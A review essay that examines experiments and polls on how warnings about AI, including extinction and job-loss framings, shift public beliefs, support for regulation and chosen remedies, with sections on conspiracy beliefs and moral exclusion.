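*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read a short text about AI's electricity use and emissions, another read about how AI saves energy, and a control group read neither. The negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the positive text raised them by 21. The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 10 points. It seemed to worsen expectations for people's own lives and work too, though those results depended on which other variables the analysis adjusted for.

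The positive text did not improve people's views of AI's effect on humanity. This result can't show whether fear is more persuasive than hope, because the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings and the negative one was about AI in general. People who read the positive text did become more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots are unrelated to energy efficiency in buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together under the label "AI". If that is right, a warning about one kind of AI will partly work as a warning about all of them.

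Warnings about AI can also affect attitudes toward science in general. In a survey experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its dangers, while others read a parallel article on its benefits. The article on dangers covered jobs, health care, policing and schools, so it mostly used the present-harm frame. It lowered people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. It also increased their agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits changed neither view.

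In that experiment, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The groups that read one therefore contained only fairly patient readers, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

A much longer warning changed some of its readers' views about AI but had little effect on others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers and on how responsible users and developers are for harm hardly changed. The evidence was too weak to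 show whether the packet changed their views on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which one might expect it to affect most.

The loss of confidence in safety testing could matter a good deal, since people are less likely to act on a warning if they think the remedy won't work. But the researchers asked one set of questions about testing before the packet and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everyone, so part of the drop may come from the change in questions. The evidence that people came to see AI's effect on society more negatively is stronger, because they answered the same question before and after reading.

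### Beliefs move more than policy views

Warnings changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their support for regulating it. In the experiment on energy, the negative text shifted beliefs about the environment by 29 points and support for regulating AI companies by about 5, on scales of the same length. The 5-point shift was statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on dangers made people 0.80 points more negative about AI's effects on daily life but 0.21 points more supportive of federal regulation.

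The difference may arise because many people supported regulation before they read anything, so their support had less room to grow. It is also reasonable to consider more than one article before deciding what the government should do. Still, frightening the public about AI is unlikely to increase support for regulation as much as it increases fear.

Threatening messages about AI may not change what people do themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which researchers told some participants that unrestricted use of AI tools erodes skill with numbers. These participants had thought, on average, that AI improved those skills, and afterwards they thought it harmed them. Their beliefs differed from the control group's by 0.43 standard deviations. Their support for collective restrictions rose, but their own demand for AI tools stayed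 practically the same.

A parent can consistently keep paying for the tools and vote for a rule that binds everyone. Such a parent might believe both that the tools are bad for learning and that a child who goes without them will fall behind classmates who use them. Here the warning seems to have led people to a remedy that suits the problem, as the mobilizing hypothesis predicts.

The largest of these experiments measured whether people actually signed a petition, while most of the others measured only what people said they would do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation will do to the economy, or to read no statement.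 They could then choose a petition on Change.org and follow a link to sign it. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue makes people less willing to act. They report a fall of about three percentage points in willingness to sign among people who read a statement that was not pessimistic. This is a reason to doubt that reassurance or balance mobilizes people, but it does not show that threatening messages discourage them.

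### Which remedies people choose

No experiment has cleanly tested whether people alarmed about AI can tell a good remedy from a bad one, but two come fairly close.

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it escapes control. One covered only the danger, another described promising efforts to reduce it, and the third combined the two, moving from fear to hope.

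The fear article raised estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect.

Roniger's results for remedies followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

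Roniger attributes the hopeful article's strong results partly to efficacy, because its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which would fit older research on fear appeals. But the hopeful article differed from the fear article in its facts as well as its mood, so it is hard to know whether hope or information caused the effect. Roniger advises caution about the results and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment also can't show which readers reasoned better, since experts disagree about whether a pause or a regulator would do more good. It does suggest that a warning's tone affects which remedy people prefer, even when the danger is the same.

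Battiston and colleagues offered a wider choice of remedies. In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement had evidently taken it in, since they were 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons.

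The researchers then asked about nine specific policies. All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts, so reading that AI would create jobs had about the same effect on these measures as reading that it would destroy them. Other effects differed in sensible ways. The pessimistic statement produced more support for taxing robots than the optimistic one did, and only the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for tax credits for innovation.

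So the alarming messages made people want the government to act, but did not make them much more selective about which policies they supported. This mildly supports the narrowing hypothesis, but the reassuring messages made people no more selective than the alarming ones did. Participants were not told what any of the policies would cost or how well it would work, so they had little basis for choosing between them.

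### Ranking messages by best-worst scaling

Which warning to use is a separate question from whether warnings change minds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last.

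The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling. People see a few messages at a time and pick the ones they find most and least compelling. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 45 | 5 | +40 |
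| Chatbots can harm children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| AI threatens your privacy | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| AI could end humanity | 5 | 60 | −55 |

A message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling. The method separates messages well because people have to choose and can't call everything "very persuasive". In the real test, each person made 15 such choices among four messages drawn at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. The ranking is probably reliable for these 18 messages.

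But the scores always add up to zero, so some message has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. In the invented example, the scores could be the same whether the message about the end of humanity persuaded 30 of the 100 people to sign a petition and the message about jobs persuaded 31, or none of the four messages persuaded anyone. The method has no control group and doesn't compare people's views before and after reading, so it can't show that any message changed a mind. The extinction messages' last place is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that catastrophe headlines make people think AI is more dangerous.

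Each theme had only three messages, so a single weak sentence can also lower a theme's score. This happened to the mental health theme, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public to demand action. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. They explain the messages' failure partly by terror management theory, but replications have not reproduced that theory's best-known finding. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, as the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest.

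Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to build demand for policies that would also reduce the larger dangers. This might work, but the test did not ask people about any policy, so it offers no evidence that someone worried about chatbots and children would support measures against loss of control. The advice is also hard to reconcile with good reasoning. The researchers note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and that the suicide of a teenager who used a chatbot may lead people to overestimate how often such suicides happen. Yet they recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that followed this advice could raise support for AI safety but leave people with a less accurate picture of AI.

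FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the research behind this advice, which combined interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024.

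### Hearing the other side

Outside experiments, people who hear a warning about AI often hear someone dispute it too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human goals because they learn from human writing.

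Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the questions both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54, or 61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. New arguments should move newcomers more than people who have heard them before, so this pattern is roughly what good reasoning would produce, but it would also appear if newcomers were easier to persuade.

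People's confidence in their estimates also rose, with the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than just become confused. But an hour spent discussing a question on which experts disagree could reasonably leave a newcomer less sure. In the experiment on energy use, people who read any of the messages, positive or negative, rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, apparently because they had noticed how much they didn't know.

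The Harvard survey is weak evidence about cause and effect. It had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the paper's two authors was the speaker. It does at least report the people who became less worried. *Paper Summary* describes an early study of 500 Americans and Dutch people in which researchers showed people media items about extinction and counted a success whenever someone's estimate of the risk rose. Between 26% and 64% of people raised their estimate, depending on the item. But the researchers treated a fall in the estimate as no change, so even careless answers that varied at random would have produced a good number of successes.

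Battiston and colleagues tested whether a message's effect depends on what people already believe. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who had been hopeful about AI and automation, and the optimistic one on people who had been gloomy. Both messages brought people's views closer together, which is unusual for a political subject. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, had left AI alone.

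This openness may mean that people were fair-minded enough to consider an argument against their own view, or that they had no firm view to defend. Only about 24% of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and only about 12% could say roughly how many industrial robots their country has per thousand workers. Views based on so little knowledge are easy to change, and a later message could change them back. The data come from late 2024, a year before President Trump's order against state AI laws, and people may be less open-minded now that party leaders have taken sides.

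### Wording, pictures and messengers

The particular words and images that critics of AI rhetoric often object to made surprisingly little difference in these experiments. Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans, separate from those who read the Doomsday packet, neutral articles about AI in two versions. One version used human-like language, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other described the same systems as mechanisms. The evidence favored no difference between the versions on all but one outcome, for which it was inconclusive. The researchers point out that an effect could still build up over years of reading.

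*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* combined short texts with images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The images did not influence opinion, but the texts had a modest effect. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read one sentence about its promise and 55% among those who read one sentence warning that it could end humanity.

The message about energy use also had almost the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. In older fear-appeal experiments, a credible source made a warning much more effective, but here both sources were fairly respectable and gave the same information. A warning from a company that sells AI, or from a politician the reader dislikes, might have been much less effective.

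### What the experiments measured

Most of these measurements came soon after the message, so they can't show whether the effects last until an election or until a law passes. The participants were members of the public. Policymakers have taken part in surveys, such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, but these experiments did not include them as a group.

None of the experiments described so far used the rival-state frame either. GovAI (2019), a research center on AI governance, did examine messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China, and concluded that communicating its dangers requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. That work predates ChatGPT and the American policies now based on this frame.

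The table compares the main studies against the four tests of reasoning quality. "Change only" means the researchers recorded whether people's views changed but did not vary the quality of the evidence or the remedy.

| Study | Belief moves with evidence | Support depends on whether a policy works | Costs and other risks stay in view | People resist falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Change only | Change only | Yes, for present harms | Listed as an outcome, but no results in the article |
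| May 2024 articles on dangers and benefits | Change only | Change only | One question weighing benefits against risks | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Change only | Change only | Partly: effects on other views of AI | No |
| *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* | Change only | Partly: own use compared with collective limits | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Partly: effects by prior belief | Partly: nine policies, with no information on how well they work | No | Factual questions, but only before the message |
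| Roniger | Change only | Partly: whether people thought regulation would work | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Change only | Partly: confidence in safety testing | Partly: views on AI and jobs | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Partly: the audience heard counterarguments | No | No | No |

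## Surveys of what people who see AI as a threat believe and support

Surveys show how common each fear about AI is and which beliefs tend to go together. They record what people think after years of hearing about AI from many sources, so they can't isolate the effect of a single warning. An experiment can do that for the minutes after people read it.

### American opinion in late 2026

Few Americans are enthusiastic about AI. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how they felt about its increased use in daily life. 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this survey with four others that worded the question differently. Negative views outnumbered positive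 ones in all five, but the wording affected the margin. Only 9% gave a positive answer when Pew and Gallup offered a middle option, while 34% chose good when Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good.

Fear of catastrophe also seems common, but the percentage depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. When YouGov asked about concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, even though "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. The two polls also differed in method and date, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". Neither question measured how likely people think extinction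 is, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

More people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

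Support for regulation is very high. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but that question mentions no drawback, so it is easy to agree with. A more informative result is that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that the public would rather slow AI than stop it. Most people who worry about human survival therefore don't seem to want companies to stop.

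The rival-state frame has much less public support than its influence on American policy might suggest. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people rated each goal separately. A question that made them choose between the two would have better tested President Trump's argument against a slowdown, which is that China would gain from it.

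These polls asked about AI on its own, so they don't show how it ranks against the cost of living or health care. Concern about AI may not decide many votes, since Battiston and colleagues found that far more people say they will sign a petition than sign it. Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

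### Whether the September 2026 warnings changed minds

On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had 6.1 million. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the heads of leading AI companies drew more attention to the subject by calling for a slowdown. If prominent warnings quickly change public opinion, polls from the following weeks should show it.

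The evidence is mixed. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. At the end of September, the figures were 53% and 34%. But people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI's effect on their daily lives, so this question could easily miss the change that Coxon's post was most likely to cause.

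By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern is rising. YouGov uses an online panel that people sign up for themselves. Roser excluded polls of this kind because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. But a panel with the same bias each time can still detect a change, so the reported rise deserves some weight.

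Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier. In May, 71% of people told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and in late September 64% told the Associated Press and NORC the same. The two organizations recruit their panels differently, so the lower figure does not establish that the warnings had calmed people down.

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the warnings, because OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time and the midterm elections were approaching. The same problem affects the largest shift in Pew's records, when the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. In that period, ChatGPT became popular and hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

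The overall figure has hardly changed since, but only because changes among different age groups have cancelled out. The table shows the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The job market might explain this difference, which is hard to explain by warnings that reach everyone. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%.

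Concern can also fall while the warnings continue. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good dropped from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

### Perceived risk and support for bans

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to see which beliefs were associated with support for restricting AI. They distinguished between softer measures, such as slowing development, and stronger ones, such as banning some advanced systems.

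People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both a slowdown and a ban. This is consistent, since people who think a technology is very dangerous can be expected to want protection from it. But the survey can't show whether people who supported both measures had considered each one or would favor anything that sounds protective.

Support for both kinds of restriction was higher among people who trusted the government more, and lower among people who trusted AI companies or AI technology. This fits the research on efficacy, since a person who doubts that the government can enforce a ban has less reason to want one.

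The connection between trust and regulation may have changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president. By February 2026, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). They are also the more worried party. If the 2023 connection still held, their growing skepticism should have made them less keen on restrictions. Yet in late September 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Perhaps people can distrust current officials and still want rules, especially if they imagine someone else enforcing them. The safety standards in Quinnipiac's question were "independent", which may have been part of their appeal.

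### How beliefs about AI fit together

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) tried to map how beliefs about AI connect with one another, whereas most studies of this kind estimate how strongly each belief predicts support for regulation. They used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

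Their method, a Bayesian network, is a diagram in which arrows link answers that help predict each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of left-wing voters and 50% of right-wing voters want legal rules for AI. One might think that party loyalty directly shapes opinions about AI law. But suppose also that 90% of people who think the EU's plans are too weak want legal rules, whichever way they vote, and so do 40% of everyone else. If 60% of left-wing voters think the plans too weak and only 20% of right-wing voters do, that alone produces the whole gap:

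- Left: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%
- Right: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

Once we know what someone thinks of the EU's plans, their vote tells us nothing more about whether they want legal rules. The diagram would therefore have an arrow from voting to the view of the plans and another from that view to support for rules, but none directly from voting to support. In symbols:

P(vote, view, support) = P(vote) × P(view | vote) × P(support | view)

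The vertical bar means "given". When a survey has dozens of questions, a computer searches for the diagram that best predicts people's answers without using too many arrows. Cremaschi and colleagues repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of their data and combined the results, so that the final diagram would not depend on a few unusual people.

In the German data, support for legal rules depended strongly on what people thought of the EU's plans. That is almost true by definition, since someone who finds the plans too strict will often be less keen on legal rules in general. Whether people had heard of the plans depended mostly on how interested they were in AI and whether they looked for information.

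Cremaschi and colleagues then compared Germans who saw AI as a risk with those who saw it as an opportunity. Among those who saw a risk, attitudes, including support for AI laws, were more tightly linked to one another and to political orientation. Among those who saw an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on their judgment of the policy itself. The researchers call the first pattern ideological and the second technocratic.

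This gives some support to the narrowing hypothesis, because worried people seem to rely more on politics and less on the content of the policy. It also fits poorly with affective intelligence theory, which predicts that anxious people set their political habits aside. But the groups overlapped, because many people said AI was both a risk and an opportunity and the researchers counted them in both. The researchers also ruled out arrows from beliefs about AI to voting, so the diagram could not have shown that fear of AI affects how people vote. And relying on one's politics isn't always poor reasoning. A left-wing voter may distrust large companies for reasons that also apply to companies that build AI.

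In American polls, Republicans and Democrats largely agree that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers, but they disagree much more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. The parties used to be about equally concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A modest gap had opened a year later, when the figures were 49% and 56%.

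### Perceived threat and conspiracy beliefs

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people who feel threatened by AI are more likely to believe falsehoods about it. It reports four studies with 1,897 people in total.

The first was a survey of 300 people recruited online. Participants rated how much AI made them fear for themselves and for society, and how far they agreed with ten statements about conspiracies. Five statements described conspiracies by humans and five described conspiracies by AI itself. The table shows how strongly agreement with these statements correlated with other beliefs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

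| Belief or feeling | Correlation with conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|
| AI threatens society | 0.63 |
| AI threatens me | 0.59 |
| AI leaves me without control over my life | 0.54 |
| AI can operate without humans | 0.32 |
| AI is intelligent | 0.09 (not significant) |
| AI's interests match those of humans | −0.19 |

A correlation of 0.63 is large for survey research. It means differences in how threatened people felt could statistically account for about 40% of the differences in their conspiracy beliefs. Most people did not hold these beliefs strongly, since the average was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7.

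The other three studies were experiments in which participants read about an AI system, such as one used for shopping or banking. The researchers varied how independently the system worked and how well its interests matched those of its users. Participants agreed more with the conspiracy statements when the AI was more autonomous and when its interests matched less well. The last experiment found this in both the United States and China. In most cases, this seemed to happen partly because the descriptions made people feel that AI threatened society. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the description of the AI, not the feeling of threat.

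People who use the loss-of-control frame describe AI in much the same way, as a system that acts on its own and doesn't share our interests. The experiments therefore suggest that warnings about loss of control might increase conspiracy beliefs, though none tested a warning about extinction.

It is less clear that these beliefs are false. One statement, that governments and companies use AI to monitor individuals constantly, violating their privacy, is an exaggeration in most places, but many reasonable people would partly agree with it. Another, that AI "intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity", describes today's systems poorly but resembles what some researchers fear from future ones. Someone who had read a careful argument about losing control of AI and someone who had watched a video about a secret plot could both score highly. To measure gullibility,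 researchers would need plainly false statements, including some unrelated to AI.

### Distrust, ideology and well-founded fear

Distrust might explain much of the link between threat and conspiracy beliefs. Someone who thinks powerful people generally lie will probably expect AI to do harm and also suspect a plot. If distrust correlated at 0.8 with each belief, it would produce a correlation of 0.64 between them (0.8 × 0.8), about as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, even if neither belief affected the other. But a correlation of 0.8 would be unusually strong, and a more ordinary 0.5 would produce a correlation of only 0.25, so distrust probably isn't the whole explanation.

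In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024, found that concern about AI varied with how much people trust science, whether they have used a chatbot, and whether they think innovators should wait until a technology is known to be safe. People already hold many of these attitudes when they first hear a warning about AI.

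Causation may also run the other way, since people who already believe that the authorities use AI to control them have reason to feel threatened by it. Some people feel threatened because they have noticed a real danger. If a programmer worries about AI after watching it do most of her job, that evidence causes both her fear and her support for regulation. A survey that records only her answers can't distinguish her from someone who has the same fear for no good reason.

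Most people seem to understand AI poorly, though it would help to know whether worried people understand it better or worse than others. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. While 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, on average they correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about it as accurate or inaccurate, and random guessing would average 50%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Much of the optimism about AI may therefore be as poorly informed as the fear.

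### What local officials expect and how prepared they feel

Evidence about policymakers is scarcer and older. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

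Most expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization over the coming decades, and to threaten American democracy. They also expected it to harm employment and increase inequality, though some foresaw benefits for innovation and transportation. Many were unsure about other questions, such as whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, a majority of whom supported it by 2023. The researchers think ChatGPT is a likely reason but can't rule out others. Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views about what AI would do but differed more about policy. The 2026 polls of the public show a similar pattern, which suggests that people can agree about a danger and still disagree about how to address it.

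The officials favored policies on data privacy, safety and unemployment caused by AI, but strongly opposed a universal basic income, even though most expected AI to lead to job losses. This is some evidence against the idea that people who see a threat will accept almost any protection from it. But their opposition may be weak evidence of how they reason about AI, because politicians have opinions about a universal basic income that have nothing to do with AI.

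Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and thought they were unlikely to face any in the next few years. Many therefore favored regulation they did not feel ready to design. Such officials may copy rules from elsewhere, and local rules can spread further than the people who wrote them expect. For example, Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

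## Does an AI threat narrow or widen concern for others?

Nearly every rule about AI burdens someone, and the officials who write it have to decide whose burdens to count. Fear of AI could narrow or widen the group they consider. People who feel threatened by machines might unite against immigrants and foreigners, or they might notice how much they have in common with every other human. Psychologists have published evidence for both effects. They have also asked whether people who fear AI become less willing to treat AI systems well, which would matter if some of those systems had feelings.

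### The moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks should count. Early studies asked people only whether a being was inside or outside it. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes a finer measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants assign each item on a list that includes relatives, strangers, animals, plants and parts of the environment to one of four zones.

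| Zone | What it means | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | The highest moral concern, and a duty to ensure their welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with a weaker duty | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no personal duty | 1 |
| Outside | No moral standing, so it makes no sense to worry about their treatment | 0 |

Someone who puts a sister in the inner circle, a foreign stranger in the outer circle, a chicken at the fringes and a murderer outside scores 6 for those four. The total for the whole list measures how widely and deeply the person's concern extends. Most people put family and friends first, then members of their own group, then other groups, then the more sentient animals. The total doesn't reflect that order, so a person who cares deeply about forests and hardly at all about foreigners can get the same score as someone with the opposite priorities.

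The scores predict whether people say they would donate money or a kidney, and whether they would put humanitarian needs before their country's interests, even after Crimston and colleagues account for older measures such as empathy.

The size of people's circle of concern also depends on the task. In an experiment by Laham, people who decided which beings to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who decided which to include. If officials think the same way, a ministry that starts with an empty list of affected groups may end up with a shorter list than one that starts with every group and removes some.

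How much weight officials give to people abroad can change whether a policy looks worthwhile. Suppose a government considers barring people abroad from using its country's best AI models. The ban would prevent 100 units of harm to its own citizens but cause 150 units of harm abroad through lost medicine and schooling. If officials give everyone equal weight, the ban does more harm than good. If they give foreigners half weight, the harm abroad counts as 75 and the ban looks worthwhile. If they give foreigners no weight, the harm abroad counts as zero and they have no reason to estimate it.

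Many people think a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and giving foreigners' interests half weight may be defensible. Giving them no weight is much harder to defend, and it ignores some of the people affected, even if officials have estimated the danger from AI perfectly.

### Threat and moral exclusion

Moral exclusion means treating a group as though fairness doesn't apply to it. *The Relationship Between Collective Narcissism and Group-Based Moral Exclusion* (Hadarics, Szabó and Kende, 2020) reports a survey of it among 1,059 members of Hungary's ethnic majority. About half answered questions about Muslim immigrants and the rest about Roma. The researchers measured exclusion by asking whether fairness applies to the group, whether respondents would share community resources with it, and whether they would make sacrifices for its well-being.

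They measured threat with three statements, two about the group endangering Hungarians' health or physical safety and one about its values conflicting with Hungarian values. Psychologists call threats to safety, jobs or resources "realistic" and threats to identity, values or status "symbolic", so this measure combined the two.

People who felt more threatened by a group were much more likely to exclude it, with a correlation of 0.77 for Muslim immigrants and 0.63 for Roma. Social distance explained some of this link. The researchers measured it by asking how comfortable people would be having someone from the group as a colleague or as their child's partner. After they adjusted for distance, politics and other factors, the link was 0.45 for Muslim immigrants but only 0.15 for Roma.

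The difference is interesting because very few Muslim immigrants lived in Hungary, while Roma made up 5 to 8% of the population. Since 2015, right-wing politicians had presented Muslim immigration as a danger to national security. Hadarics and colleagues suggest that when public debate stresses a threat from a group, it gives people a justification for excluding that group. Their result fits this idea but can't establish it, because Hungarians' attitudes to Muslims and Roma differ for many other reasons.

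The wish to exclude may also come before the perceived threat, since someone who already wants to deny a group help may decide that the group is dangerous to feel better about the decision. As evidence that threat leads to exclusion, Hadarics and colleagues cite a study by Leite and colleagues that questioned the same people more than once. Perceived threat predicted later moral exclusion, but exclusion did not predict later threat. Hadarics and colleagues also cite experiments in which people became more exclusionary after researchers changed how threatening or distant a target seemed.

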